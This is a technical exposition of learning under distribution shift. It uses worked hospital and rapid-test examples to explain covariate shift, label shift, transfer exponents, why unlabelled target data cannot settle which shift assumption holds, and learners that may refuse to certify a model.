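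Unlabelled images can be indispensable when the final model must be simple, such as a short checklist. Suppose one permitted checklist fails on patients under 40 and another on patients over 70. The better choice depends on the ages of T's patients, which the engineers can check without any diagnoses. For such cases, Ben-David's slides describe labelling T's images with a more flexible model, then fitting the simple model to those labels. The simple model inherits any mistakes the flexible one makes.

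For the flexible model, the slides use the nearest neighbour rule, which gives each image from T the label of the most similar labelled image from S. Its guarantee needs smooth labels. Let l(x) be the probability of pneumonia given x. For any rate L, let φ(L) be the share of patients x that have some x′ with

|l(x) − l(x′)| > L · ‖x − x′‖

A small φ(L) means that the diagnosis changes abruptly only in places where few patients lie. With k measurements per patient, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, and m labelled cases from S, covariate shift gives

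expected target error ≤ 2 · opt + φ(L) + 4L · (√k / C) · m^(−1/(k+1))

where opt is the lowest target error that any predictor could achieve. The number of possible inputs has disappeared. C now compares how often patients fall in regions of the input space, so the hospitals need to share kinds of patient but not identical images.

However, the number of labelled cases needed rises steeply with k, the number of measurements. Suppose ill and healthy patients always lie at least 0.1 apart, so that L can be 10 with φ(L) = 0. Suppose also that opt is 0 and C is 1/2. To bring the bound down to 10%, the learner then needs 640,000 labelled cases for one measurement, 1.4 billion for two, and more than 10^37 for ten. Fewer may be enough in practice, since these numbers come from an upper bound.

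Smoothness is also partly an assumption about T's labels. We can use S's records to check whether similar patients at S tend to share a diagnosis, but we need T's diagnoses to check whether patients at T share the diagnosis of similar patients at S.

### What a source sample is worth

Even when a source sample is useful, the distance d is a poor guide to how useful. Hanneke and Kpotufe (2019), in *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, propose a finer measure, the transfer exponent. Write E_S(h) for the excess error of h at S, meaning its error minus the lowest error in H, and E_T(h) for the same quantity at T. A number ρ is a transfer exponent if, for some constant K and every h in H,

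E_T(h)^ρ ≤ K · E_S(h)

The smallest such ρ is best. If the labels contain no noise, n labelled cases from S are about as useful as n^(1/ρ) labelled cases from T, up to constant factors. For example, 10,000 cases from S are about as useful as 10,000 from T if ρ = 1, but only about as useful as 100 if ρ = 2.

One of their examples shows how d can be misleading. Scores are uniform between 0 and 2 in S and between 0 and 1 in T, and in both hospitals the ill patients are those with scores below 1/2. For cut-off rules, d is 1, so the usual bound on target error is the source error plus 50 percentage points. Yet no cut-off has a target error more than twice its source error, so ρ is 1 and a learner can bring its target error arbitrarily close to 0 with enough data from S alone. The distance is large because of cut-offs that the learner can rule out using S's labels.

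The exponent also depends on the direction of transfer, whereas d is the same both ways. Suppose the correct cut-off is 1/2 in both hospitals and T's scores are uniform between 0 and 1, while S has few borderline patients, with density 4 · |x − 1/2|. A cut-off that is off by 0.1 then misdiagnoses 2% of S's patients, which an engineer at S might well accept, but 10% of T's. In transfer from T to S, a model with a 10% error at T would have a 2% error at S.

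Since E_T(h) depends on T's diagnoses, nobody can calculate ρ without them. Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore define a second exponent, which replaces the two excess errors with the rates at which h disagrees with the best rule for S. Source labels and unlabelled images are enough to estimate those rates. But disagreement with S's best rule limits the error at T only if that rule is also best for T, which they assume in most of their analysis. If it is not, the bound still includes that rule's excess error at T, however many cases S supplies.

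They also turn the idea into a test for when the learner can stop collecting data from S. Among all the models in H that fit S's labelled data about equally well, the learner finds the one that disagrees with the chosen model on the largest share of T's images. If that share is small enough, the learner can stop. The test depends on the same assumption. In the alternating-points construction with a thousand points per hospital, the cut-offs that make no errors at S agree about 99.9% of T's patients, but when all of T's patients are ill, every one of these cut-offs is wrong about those patients.

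### Averaging over possible hospitals

Dong and colleagues object that worst-case analysis gives too much weight to cases that are hard but rare. They replace the single unknown pair of hospitals with a probability distribution π over triples. Each triple consists of an input distribution for S, an input distribution for T, and a labelling rule that both hospitals share, so covariate shift always holds. The learner knows π but not which triple is real, and its risk is its target error averaged over π.

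The best possible learner then takes a vote:

1. It discards every labelling that contradicts S's labelled cases and uses Bayes' rule to weight the others, given all the data from both hospitals.
2. For each image at T, it adds up the weights of the labellings that call the patient ill, and does the same for those that call the patient healthy.
3. It predicts the diagnosis with the larger total.

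The chance of a mistake on an image is the weight of the losing side. The average of this chance over T's images, e*, is the lowest risk any learner can achieve with these data.

Dong and colleagues also measure how divided the vote is. Their posterior target label uncertainty, U, is the average entropy of the vote over T's images. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the entropy is 0 bits when the vote is unanimous and 1 bit when it is tied. Any learner's risk is at least U²/4 + e*².

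In one of their examples, each patient is a point on a circle, and a straight line through the centre separates the ill from the healthy. Before seeing any data, the learner considers every angle of the line equally likely, and either side equally likely to be the ill one. S's patients fill the lower right quarter of the circle. Suppose they are all ill, which means the line does not cross that quarter.

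If T's patients fill the upper left quarter, they must all be healthy, because opposite points lie on opposite sides of any line through the centre. The vote is unanimous, and both U and the risk are 0, even though the hospitals have no patients in common.

If T's patients fill the upper right quarter instead, the line may cross it anywhere. Let u be a patient's position in that quarter, from 0 at the edge next to S's patients to 1 at the far edge. The patient is ill if the line crosses beyond u, which has probability 1 − u. The learner therefore predicts illness when u is below 1/2 and health when it is above. Its chance of error is the smaller of u and 1 − u, which averages 1/4, so e* is 25%. U is 0.72 bits (the paper's figure of 0.5 uses natural logarithms), and the lower bound is 0.13 + 0.06, or about 19%.

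For two labels, the bound seems to add little, because anyone who can compute the votes on T's images can estimate e* directly by averaging the weight of the losing side.

A worst-case analysis of the same example gives 50%. If the line crosses at the far edge, all of T's patients are ill, and if it crosses at the near edge, none are. These are the two labellings from the 2010 theorems of Ben-David and colleagues. The average is lower because π spreads its weight evenly over the crossing points, so these two extremes get almost none.

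Nothing in the data supports that even spread. Other beliefs about where the line crosses fit the same data equally well:

| Belief about T, given that all of S's patients are ill | e* | U |
|---|---|---|
| The line is equally likely to cross anywhere | 25% | 0.72 bits |
| T's patients are all ill or all healthy, with equal probability | 50% | 1 bit |
| T's patients are all ill with 99% probability, otherwise all healthy | 1% | 0.08 bits |

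More labelled cases from S or unlabelled images from T would not help to choose between these rows. An engineer who adopts the last row can report an expected error of 1% and still misdiagnose everyone at T. The choice of π has replaced the condition on the two hospitals as the assumption that no one can verify.

In another of their examples, a prior allows a risk of 0 even though d takes its largest possible value. S's patients lie along one vertical line and T's along another. Under π, the boundary between ill and healthy always passes through a known point in the middle of S's patients and through the middle of T's. The learner can therefore locate the boundary using unlabelled images from T, and one labelled case from S, away from the known point, shows which side is ill. But π in effect fixes the share of T's patients who are ill at exactly half. If 90% of them were ill, the images would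 look the same, but a boundary through the middle would misdiagnose 40%.

Dong and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners often cannot specify π precisely, but expect that they sometimes can, for example when related graphical models describe the two input distributions. Their claim that the hard cases are rare also needs support from outside the data, because measuring how often adaptation fails requires target settings with checked labels.

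### When someone chooses the hard case

The average error is useful to a company that installs its model in hundreds of hospitals, if π describes those hospitals well. A single hospital is only one draw from π. In the circle example, the error averages 25% but ranges from 0 to 50%, depending on where the line crosses.

The average is meaningless when an adversary chooses the target inputs. Suppose a spam filter's only errors are spam messages that it lets through, and these make up 1% of ordinary mail. A spammer who learns to recognise those messages can send only those. Covariate shift still holds, because the correct label for each message has not changed. But the messages are only a hundredth as common in the source as in the target, so C is 0.01. Ben-David's bound, source error divided by C, is then 100%, and the filter's actual error matches it. Because the spammer chose this target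 deliberately, it can occur even if the prior gave it almost no weight.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, study what a learner can still guarantee when an adversary picks the hospitals. They are concerned with rural clinics that have little data of their own. Nobody in this setting is hostile, but the adversary lets them avoid assuming anything about how the clinics' patients relate to those of large hospitals. The learner has labelled data from k source hospitals and none from the target clinic. If all k hospitals serve identical populations and the clinic's population is very different, no absolute guarantee is possible.

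They therefore settle for a relative guarantee. The learner keeps every predictor in H whose error is at most β at each source hospital, and its error at the clinic must be at most ε above that of the worst predictor it kept. In the circle example, if the line model is correct and the target is the opposite quarter, every kept predictor is right, so the guarantee limits the learner's error to ε. For the neighbouring quarter, a kept predictor may be wrong about every patient, so the guarantee permits an error of 100%.

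The number of labelled cases needed for this guarantee grows in proportion to k. If survivors are allowed to fail at a small fraction γ of the source hospitals, the factor k falls to 1/γ. With 1,000 hospitals and γ = 1%, that is a tenfold reduction. However, this also makes the set of survivors larger, and its worst member may do worse at the clinic.

Dwork and colleagues also consider source hospitals drawn at random from a larger population. If k is large enough, every survivor does well at all but a small share of new hospitals from that population. Labelled data from many hospitals thus partly replace the π that Dong and colleagues use. The result covers a rural clinic only if the clinic comes from the same population as the sources, and it never covers the spammer.

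## Why unlabelled target data cannot confirm covariate shift or label shift

Tasche (2022), in *Factorizable Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification*, writes that without target labels nobody can know in advance whether covariate shift or label shift has occurred. An engineer with a large archive of unlabelled images from T therefore cannot check either assumption before relying on it. Tasche adds that estimates made under the two assumptions tend to "differ conspicuously". A single yes-or-no test is enough to show how far apart these estimates can be.

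### One set of test results, two opposite recommendations

A rapid test for pneumonia now replaces the X-ray, so x is 1 for a positive result and 0 for a negative one. At S, half of the patients have pneumonia. The test is positive for 90% of the patients with pneumonia (its sensitivity) and negative for 60% of those without it (its specificity). A model that repeats the test result, y = x, is therefore right about 75% of S's patients. The test is positive for 65% of all patients at S and 85% at T, where nobody knows the diagnoses.

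Suppose first that label shift holds. T's ill patients then test positive 90% of the time and its healthy patients 40% of the time, as at S. If π is the share of T's patients who are ill, also called the prevalence, then

0.9π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.85

which gives a prevalence of 90%. The model y = x is right about 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87% of T's patients. Calling everyone ill does better, at 90%.

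Suppose instead that covariate shift holds, so each test result carries the same chance of pneumonia as at S. That chance is 0.45/0.65 = 69.2% after a positive test and 0.05/0.35 = 14.3% after a negative one. T's prevalence is then 0.85 × 69.2% + 0.15 × 14.3% = 61%. The model y = x is right 71.7% of the time, compared with 61% for calling everyone ill.

| Among 10,000 patients at T | Label shift | Covariate shift |
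|---|---|---|
| Positive test, ill | 8,100 | 5,885 |
| Positive test, healthy | 400 | 2,615 |
| Negative test, ill | 900 | 214 |
| Negative test, healthy | 600 | 1,286 |
| Accuracy of y = x | 87% | 71.7% |
| Accuracy of calling everyone ill | 90% | 61% |

Both columns contain 8,500 positive tests and 1,500 negative ones, and T's records contain only these test results, so they cannot show which column is correct. Under label shift, 60% of patients with negative results are ill, so the engineer should ignore the test and treat everyone as ill. Under covariate shift, only 14% of them are ill, so the engineer should follow the test. Diagnoses for a few dozen patients with negative results would probably distinguish the two cases, but another million unlabelled test results would only refine the estimate that 85% of tests are positive.

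Without assumptions, the rule y = x could have any accuracy. It is always right if every patient with a positive test is ill and every other patient is healthy, always wrong if the reverse is true, and somewhere in between if the target mixes the two cases. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (Tasche, 2017) makes the same point about prevalence, which nobody can infer unless the target "inherits" some property of the source.

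### When target accuracy is identifiable

A quantity is identifiable if unlimited observable data would determine it uniquely. Suppose we know the source distribution p_S(x, y) and the target input distribution p_T(x) exactly. Proposition 1 of *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) states that, for arbitrary classifiers, target accuracy is then identifiable if and only if p_T(y|x) is.

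Anyone who knows p_T(x) and p_T(y|x) can calculate the accuracy of any classifier, which proves one direction. For the other, suppose that two different versions of p_T(y|x) both fit the data. Garg and colleagues construct a classifier that predicts "healthy" wherever illness is more likely under the first version than under the second, and "ill" wherever it is less likely. At every input where the versions differ, this classifier is wrong more often under the first version. These differences cannot cancel, so its total error is also higher under the first version.

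In the example, the probability of illness is higher under label shift than under covariate shift, both after a positive test (95.3% against 69.2%) and after a negative one (60% against 14.3%). The constructed classifier therefore predicts that everyone is healthy. Its accuracy is 10% under label shift and 39% under covariate shift. A method for estimating accuracy receives the same data in both cases, so it cannot estimate both accuracies correctly.

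Garg and colleagues conclude in Corollary 1 that, without assumptions about the classifier, no method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift. They say their own method, average thresholded confidence, must therefore also fail on some shifts. Their proposition also implies that estimating the accuracy of arbitrary models is as hard as finding the best predictor for T, because both require p_T(y|x).

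The accuracy of one particular classifier can be identifiable under weaker assumptions, as Garg and colleagues' Example 1 illustrates. Each class has normally distributed scores with its own mean and a variance of 1, and T mixes the same two distributions in different proportions from S. Covariate shift and label shift both fit such data. Garg and colleagues state that the two assumptions give different errors for every classifier, but their proof contains a sign error and the statement is false. Suppose that half of S's patients are ill, that healthy patients score 0 on average and ill patients 2, and that the model uses a cut-off of 1. Its error is 15.9% at S and, because the problem is symmetric around the cut-off, also 15.9% at T under either assumption, whatever T's proportions. An engineer who knew that one of the two assumptions held could report this model's accuracy without knowing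 which, but would need to know which to find the best cut-off for T.

With the sign corrected, the calculation gives a useful formula for any problem with two classes:

accuracy under label shift − accuracy under covariate shift = (π_T − π_S) · (A − B)

Here π_S is the prevalence at S, and π_T is the prevalence at T as estimated under label shift. A is the sum of p_S(x|ill) · p_S(x|healthy) / p_S(x) over the inputs that the classifier calls ill, and B is the same sum over the inputs it calls healthy. In the rapid-test example, the term is 0.554 for a positive result and 0.171 for a negative one. The gap is 0.4 × (0.554 − 0.171), or 15.3 percentage points, for y = x, and 0.4 × 0.725, or 29 points, for calling everyone ill. The two assumptions disagree because some inputs occur in both classes at S. If none did, A and B would both be 0, and the assumptions would agree about every classifier.

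Estimating a fixed classifier's accuracy at T also requires less than full label shift. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) calculates this accuracy from the classifier's sensitivity and specificity in each demographic group at S, and each group's size and estimated prevalence at T. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity in each group are the same at T as at S. That could be true even if the images changed in many ways, but nobody can check it without T's diagnoses.

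### Refuting an assumption and confirming it

Unlabelled inputs can rule out label shift. If ill patients look the same in both hospitals and so do healthy ones, then T's inputs must be a mixture of S's two classes. *Robust Label Shift Quantification* (2025) describes source and target this way, as two mixtures with the same components. For the rapid test, such a mixture can produce any rate of positive results from 40%, if nobody is ill, to 90%, if everyone is. A true rate of 95% at T would rule out label shift, because the earlier equation would give a prevalence of 110%. An observed rate above 90% could also be due to sampling error. If the true rate were 90%, 19 positives out of 20 would be unremarkable, but 1,900 out of 2,000 would not.

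Standard software can hide this warning. The equation is a simple case of the ratio estimator studied in *Quantification Under Prior Probability Shift* (Vaz, Izbicki and Stern, 2018). That estimator trims its estimates to lie between 0 and 1, so it would return 100% here. Lipton and colleagues replace negative class weights with 0, because training with a negative weight would favour mistakes on that class. Both steps are sensible for estimation, but it is better to look at the untrimmed value first when judging whether label shift is plausible.

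A positive rate of 85% fits label shift perfectly, but so does every other rate between 40% and 90%. A continuous score, such as a model's estimated probability of pneumonia, gives label shift more chances to fail. Vaz and colleagues designed a test for this case:

1. Find the distribution of the score among S's ill patients and among its healthy ones.
2. Find the mixture of these two distributions that lies closest to the distribution of scores at T, and record the remaining distance.
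3. Simulate many data sets of the same size in which a mixture fits exactly apart from sampling error, and record the distance for each.
4. Reject label shift if very few simulated distances are as large as the real one.

(The paper's printed algorithm has the final comparison the wrong way round.)

Vaz and colleagues point out that data can pass this test even when label shift does not hold. In one of their simulations, scores at S average 0 for healthy patients and 2 for ill ones. At T, 60% of patients are ill and their scores still average 2, while the average for healthy patients varies from run to run. Label shift holds only when that average is 0. When it is 2, all of T's patients have scores distributed like those of S's ill patients. A mixture with 100% ill patients then fits perfectly, so the estimated prevalence would be 100% instead of 60%, and the test rejects label shift no more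 often than it would if label shift held.

Lipton and colleagues suggest a related test of whether label shift is a good approximation. It reweights S's data by the estimated class weights and compares the result with T's inputs. A large discrepancy counts against label shift, but a close match could also come from a case like the one Vaz and colleagues describe.

A good fit cannot favour label shift over covariate shift either, because covariate shift fits every possible set of target inputs. Whatever the mix of test results at T, each patient there could have the same chance of illness as patients at S with the same result, and covariate shift would then hold. Even a positive rate of 95% is consistent with covariate shift, and implies a prevalence of 66%. Where T has inputs that S lacks, covariate shift allows any labels for them, as in the interleaved constructions of Ben-David and colleagues.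 Engineers can look for such gaps using inputs alone, but they cannot check that way whether p(y|x) has stayed the same.

Refuting label shift does not establish covariate shift. T might have received a batch of test kits that gives more false positives, in which case neither assumption holds.

Agreement between two methods is also weak evidence for an assumption they share. Tasche (2023), in *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation*, gives two ways to estimate prevalence under covariate shift and suggests using one to check the other. The first averages S's probabilities of illness over T's patients, and the second weights S's diagnoses by p_T(x) / p_S(x). In the rapid-test example, both give 61%, because they are two ways of computing the same sum. A discrepancy would indicate badly estimated probabilities or weights. But if label shift held instead, both estimates would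 be 29 points too low and would still agree.

### What label-shift estimators and detectors test

The equation for the rapid test extends to any number of classes. For each class i that a model can predict, Lipton and colleagues write

share of T's patients predicted as i = sum over classes j of (rate at which class j receives prediction i at S) × p_T(j)

and solve these equations together for the class frequencies p_T(j). They make three assumptions: label shift holds, every class that occurs at T also occurs at S, and the table of rates, called the confusion matrix, is invertible. Engineers can check the third using S's data alone. The second can fail if T has patients with a disease that S never saw.

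If the matrix is not invertible, several sets of class frequencies fit the predictions. This happens, for example, when a model predicts only "ill" or "healthy" but the engineer wants separate frequencies for bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and healthy patients. The share of "ill" predictions gives one equation for two unknown frequencies. A matrix that is barely invertible gives unstable estimates. The rapid test is positive for 90% of ill patients and 40% of healthy ones, so an error of one point in T's positive rate changes the estimated prevalence by two points. If the test were positive for 85% of healthy patients, the same error would change the estimate by 20 points.

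Lipton and colleagues also offer a test to detect label shift, which compares the distributions of the model's predictions at S and T. Under their three assumptions, these distributions are the same if and only if the class frequencies are the same. The test therefore assumes that any shift is label shift and checks whether the class frequencies have changed. Vaz and colleagues distinguish it from their own test, which checks whether the data are compatible with label shift.

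Suppose that half of T's patients are ill, as at S, but that T uses different test kits, which come back positive for all ill patients and 70% of healthy ones. The positive rate at T is then 85%. A detector that assumes label shift would report a change in prevalence, although only the kits have changed.

Even without assuming label shift, if a fixed model's predictions have a different distribution at T, we can conclude that the inputs do too. Lipton and colleagues' test detects such differences well. On images of handwritten digits, it detected the removal of half the examples of one digit more reliably than a leading test on the raw images. But the model may be inaccurate at T even if the test detects no difference. If T's doctors defined pneumonia more broadly, the images and predictions would stay the same while many of the correct labels changed.

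Newer methods also rely on assumptions about which distributions stay fixed. *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions* (Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano, 2026) combines a few labelled cases with many unlabelled ones to test whether a distribution has moved away from a reference. It can attribute the change to y only by assuming that p(x|y) is fixed, and to p(y|x) only by assuming that p(x) is fixed. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) estimates a model's target error when only some source patients have labels. It assumes covariate shift, sufficient overlap between source and target, and that chance alone determined which source patients with the same x received a label.

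The same applies to methods that output a set of possible diagnoses and aim to include the right one at a chosen rate for patients in every class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that, under label shift, these methods can achieve that rate without target labels, but it calls label shift an identifying boundary, "not an empirical claim".

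### Weaker assumptions

Since real shifts may satisfy neither standard assumption, several researchers have proposed weaker ones. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2022), in *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift*, introduced sparse joint shift, in which the labels and a few of the features may change together in any way, but the distribution of the remaining features, given the label and those few, stays the same. Their example is a model that predicts which customers will leave a company. After training, more customers leave in some states and fewer in others, but within each state, the other features of those who leave have the same distribution as before, and so do the features of those who stay. Label shift is the special case in which the distribution of all the features, given the label, stays the same.

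Tasche gives a medical version. A test's overall sensitivity and specificity may change between two populations but stay the same among patients of the same age group and gender. One can then solve the label-shift equation separately within each group. Suppose that half of S's ill patients and half of its healthy ones are over 60, and that the rapid test behaves differently in the two age groups:

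| Age group | Positive among the ill at S | Positive among the healthy at S | Share of T's patients | Positive at T | Estimated prevalence at T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 60 | 85% | 30% | 20% | 63% | 60% |
| Over 60 | 95% | 50% | 80% | 90.5% | 90% |
| All, ignoring age | 90% | 40% | 100% | 85% | 90% |

Weighting the two groups by their size gives a prevalence of 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 90% = 84%, whereas the calculation that ignores age gives 90%. The two would have to agree under label shift, so Tasche suggests comparing them as a check. In a large sample, this discrepancy rules out label shift. The ages alone would also rule it out, since no mixture of S's two classes has 80% of people over 60. If age is the only feature that shifts, 84% is correct. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) studies a similar case, in which the chance of disease at each age changes but the symptoms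 of ill and healthy people of a given age do not.

The calculation by age assumes that age is the feature that shifted. Chen and colleagues avoid choosing a feature by assuming only that at most m features shift. They prove that the target inputs then determine the whole target distribution, provided that the other features distinguish the classes well enough. Only a few features can be allowed to shift because two competing explanations may involve different ones, and some features must stay fixed under both. If more than half of the features can shift, there may be none left. With only a test result and an age, the data cannot show which of the two shifted. Tasche calls the choice of features an open problem when theory does not settle it, and considers Chen and colleagues' two search methods questionable.

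Factorizable joint shift promises even more, since it includes both covariate shift and label shift. It requires only that the ratio between the target and source distributions has the form

p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y) = u(x) · v(y)

If v is constant, the shift is covariate shift, and if u is constant, it is label shift. Tasche proved that with two classes, when both u and v can vary, every prevalence strictly between 0 and 100% is compatible with the data. Engineers therefore can't avoid choosing between the two assumptions by estimating u and v from unlabelled inputs.

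In the rapid-test example, the odds of illness at S are 2.25 after a positive test and 1/6 after a negative one. Factorizable joint shift multiplies both by the same constant, c = v(ill) / v(healthy), to give the odds at T. Any positive c gives a valid set of diagnoses for T, because u can be chosen to match the 85% positive rate.

| c | Prevalence at T | Accuracy of y = x | Accuracy of calling everyone ill |
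|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16% | 30% | 16% |
| 1 (covariate shift) | 61% | 71.7% | 61% |
| 3 | 79% | 84% | 79% |
| 9 (label shift) | 90% | 87% | 90% |
| 100 | 98.8% | 85.5% | 98.8% |

*Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) similarly relaxes label shift by letting every class's input density change by a common factor h(x). If h must equal 1, the assumption reduces to label shift. Whether the data identify the target distribution depends on which other choices of h the analyst allows.

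Some methods return a single answer even when the data are compatible with many. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (Choi, 2026) studies a method that fits a flexible formula for p_T(x, y) / p_S(x, y) by matching the target inputs, with a penalty that favours small coefficients. The paper separates three questions: whether the formula can represent the true shift, whether the target inputs single out one version of it, and how accurately a finite sample estimates that version. If the target inputs don't single out one version, the penalty still selects one, but it "cannot supply the missing information". In the rapid-test example, if the formula has one coefficient for a positive test and one for illness, every row of the table above fits equally well. A slight penalty on the squared coefficients then selects a c of about 1.6 and a prevalence of 70%. That prevalence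 comes from the penalty, and it would change if one of the coefficients were measured on a different scale.

| Assumption | Can T's inputs refute it? | Do T's inputs determine prevalence if it holds? |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | Yes | Yes, if no class looks like a mixture of the others |
| Covariate shift | No | Yes, if S covers T |
| Sparse joint shift | Yes | Yes, if the remaining features distinguish the classes |
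| Factorizable joint shift | No, if S covers T | No, with two classes |

### Choosing an assumption from outside knowledge

People usually choose between covariate shift and label shift by asking whether the inputs cause the label or the label causes the inputs. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) gives the argument behind the image-editing question that Castro and colleagues recommend. It calls p(effect|cause) the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect, and assumes that this mechanism is independent of how common each cause is. A change in one is then no reason to expect a change in the other.

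When a model predicts an effect from its cause, x is the cause and p(y|x) is the mechanism. A change in p(x) is then no reason to doubt p(y|x), which suggests covariate shift. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of using a DNA sequence to predict how cells will splice its genes, since the splicing machinery may work the same way in species with different genomes. When a model predicts a cause from its effect, the mechanism is p(x|y), and a change in p(y) should not affect it, which suggests label shift. Their example is recognizing handwritten digits, where a person's intention to write a 7 produces the image.

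In the hospital example, the disease causes the test result, so the argument favours label shift and a prevalence of 90%. Suppose instead that x recorded whether the patient lived with someone who had pneumonia, and that the data were identical except for the column name. Exposure can cause the disease, so the argument would then favour covariate shift and a prevalence of 61%.

The data do not generally reveal the causal direction either. Schölkopf and colleagues note that with only two variables, causal models are so flexible that nobody can infer the direction without restricting them further. One such restriction is that the effect equals a function of the cause plus independent noise. This often makes the direction identifiable, but it is another assumption about the mechanism.

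Some indirect evidence supports the argument. It led to the prediction, described in *Causality for Machine Learning* (2019), that extra unlabelled inputs should help a model predict causes from effects but not effects from causes. Schölkopf and colleagues found support for this prediction in the results of three earlier studies. But the prediction concerns extra data from a single setting, so these results don't show how often a mechanism stays the same from one hospital to another.

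Even when the causal direction is clear, the argument only provides a default assumption. For example, T may have switched to a different test kit in the same month that an outbreak began. Schölkopf and colleagues acknowledge that when a model predicts a cause from its effect, a change in the inputs can come from a change in prevalence or in the mechanism, and they need further assumptions to tell which.

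Covariate shift and label shift also assume that no unobserved factor influences both x and y. Lipton and colleagues write that neither holds when such a factor exists. In the example above, age is such a factor if it affects both the risk of pneumonia and the behaviour of the test. An engineer who has T's ages can stratify by them and arrive at 84%. If the export from T leaves out the ages, the engineer has only a positive rate of 85%, which fits label shift perfectly with a prevalence of 90%.

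## Certificates from methods that may refuse to answer

The impossibility proofs of Ben-David and colleagues apply to learners that must return a predictor for every target. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, drop that requirement. Their learner has the usual data, but it may reject the target instead of returning a model. It has to meet two conditions, each with probability at least 1 − δ:

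- Soundness: if the learner accepts, its model's target error is at most ε.
- Completeness: if T's inputs have the same distribution as S's, the learner accepts.

Either condition would be trivial alone, since a learner that always rejects is sound and one that always accepts is complete. The definition places no restriction on T's inputs, but its basic form, the realizable setting, assumes that one rule in H labels every patient at both hospitals correctly, so lambda is 0.

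The older bound on target error suggests a crude version of such a learner, which estimates the input distance d and rejects if it is large. Klivans and colleagues note that this works with a moderate number of samples and gives an error of at most 2 · lambda + ε. But every known way of computing such distances takes exponential time, even for half-spaces, the rules that separate ill from healthy patients with a straight line or its higher-dimensional equivalent. Klivans and colleagues contribute a set of tests that run much faster.

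### Two tests for a straight-line rule

Suppose each patient has two measurements, x1 and x2. At S, these are independent and each follows a standard normal distribution. Patients are ill if x1 is above 0. The learner is given only that the boundary is a straight line through the origin, and must find its direction from S's labelled cases.

The disagreement-region algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the line that best fits S's labelled cases.
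2. Collect all the lines close enough to it that any of them could be the true one, given the size of the sample. Suppose these are the lines within one degree.
3. Count T's patients on whom these lines disagree. They lie in two thin wedges along the fitted line.
4. If the wedges contain more than a set share of T's patients, reject. Otherwise accept and return the fitted line.

The true line is among those collected, so the fitted line can be wrong only about patients in the wedges. The wedges take up 4 of the 360 degrees around the centre and so contain 1.1% of S's patients. To certify a target error of at most 10%, the algorithm rejects if the wedges contain more than 7.5% of T's sample, which leaves a margin for sampling error.

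The moment-matching algorithm ignores where the boundary lies and compares averages:

1. Choose a degree r, and average every product of up to 2r measurements over T's patients. For r = 1, these are the averages of x1, x2, x1², x2² and x1 · x2.
2. Reject if any average differs from its value at S by more than a small tolerance.
3. Otherwise accept. Fit the polynomial p of degree r that best predicts S's labels, coded as +1 for ill and −1 for healthy, and diagnose each patient by the sign of p.

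The proof needs two more polynomials of degree r, p_low and p_high, which enclose the true rule f everywhere and lie close together on average at S. They only have to exist, and the learner never has to find them. For every patient,

(p − f)² ≤ 2(p − p_low)² + 2(p_high − p_low)²

The right-hand side is a polynomial of degree 2r, so its average depends only on the averages the learner has compared. If those match, its average is about as small at T as at S, and p stays close to f at T. The sign of p can be wrong only where p and f differ by at least 1, so few of T's patients get a wrong diagnosis.

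The two tests respond differently to the same hospitals:

| T's patients | Share in the wedges | Disagreement regions | Moment matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same distribution as at S | 1.1% | accepts | accepts |
| x2 higher by 1 on average | 1.6% | accepts | rejects |
| Only patients with x1 above 0 | 1.1% | accepts | rejects |
| 99% of patients within 0.01 of the boundary | 56% | rejects | rejects if r is at least 2 |

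In the second and third rows, the shift does little harm to a nearly correct line, but it changes the averages. In the last row, x1 is ±10 for 1% of T's patients and ±0.01 for the rest. Its mean is 0 and its average square is 1, as at S, but a line tilted by one degree misdiagnoses 0.6% of S's patients and 28% of T's. The average of x1⁴ does differ: it is about 100 at T and 3 at S.

Disagreement regions fail as a test when there are many measurements and the boundary need not pass through the centre. With 100 measurements, a typical patient lies about 10 units from the centre. If the boundary is also 10 units away, practically nobody at S is ill, and the boundary's direction cannot be inferred from S's records. The possible boundaries then disagree about roughly half of S's own patients, so the test would reject a hospital identical to S. For such cases, Klivans and colleagues use moment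 matching to confirm that T's patients rarely lie far out in any one direction, and then return a rule that calls everyone healthy. They use disagreement regions when S's sample contains enough ill patients and enough healthy ones.

### What the tests cost

The running time depends on the class of rules, on S's input distribution and on whether one rule has to fit both hospitals perfectly. With k measurements per patient, Klivans and colleagues give these figures:

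| Rules in H | Inputs at S | Perfect rule needed? | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-spaces through the centre | Normal, or a similar single-peaked distribution | No | Polynomial in k/ε |
| All half-spaces | Normal | Yes | k^O(log(1/ε)) |
| All half-spaces | Normal | No | about k^O(1/ε²) |
| Decision trees of size s | Independent, evenly split yes-or-no findings | No | k^O(log(s/ε)) |

If we ignore the constants in the exponents, 100 measurements and an ε of 10% give about 40,000 steps for the second row and 10^200 for the third.

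For some classes, certifying a model for a second hospital is much harder than learning one for the first. One example is monotone rules on k yes-or-no findings, where an extra finding can never change the prediction from ill to healthy. Known methods learn these rules for a single hospital in time roughly exponential in √k. For large k, a learner that certifies a target error of 10% needs at least 2^(0.04k) cases from one of the two hospitals. In ordinary learning without noise, an engineer can check a model on held-out labelled cases, but the target hospital T supplies none.

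When one half-space fits both hospitals perfectly, however, certifying it for T takes less time than is believed necessary to learn a half-space from noisy labels at a single hospital. Klivans and colleagues therefore call the two tasks incomparable.

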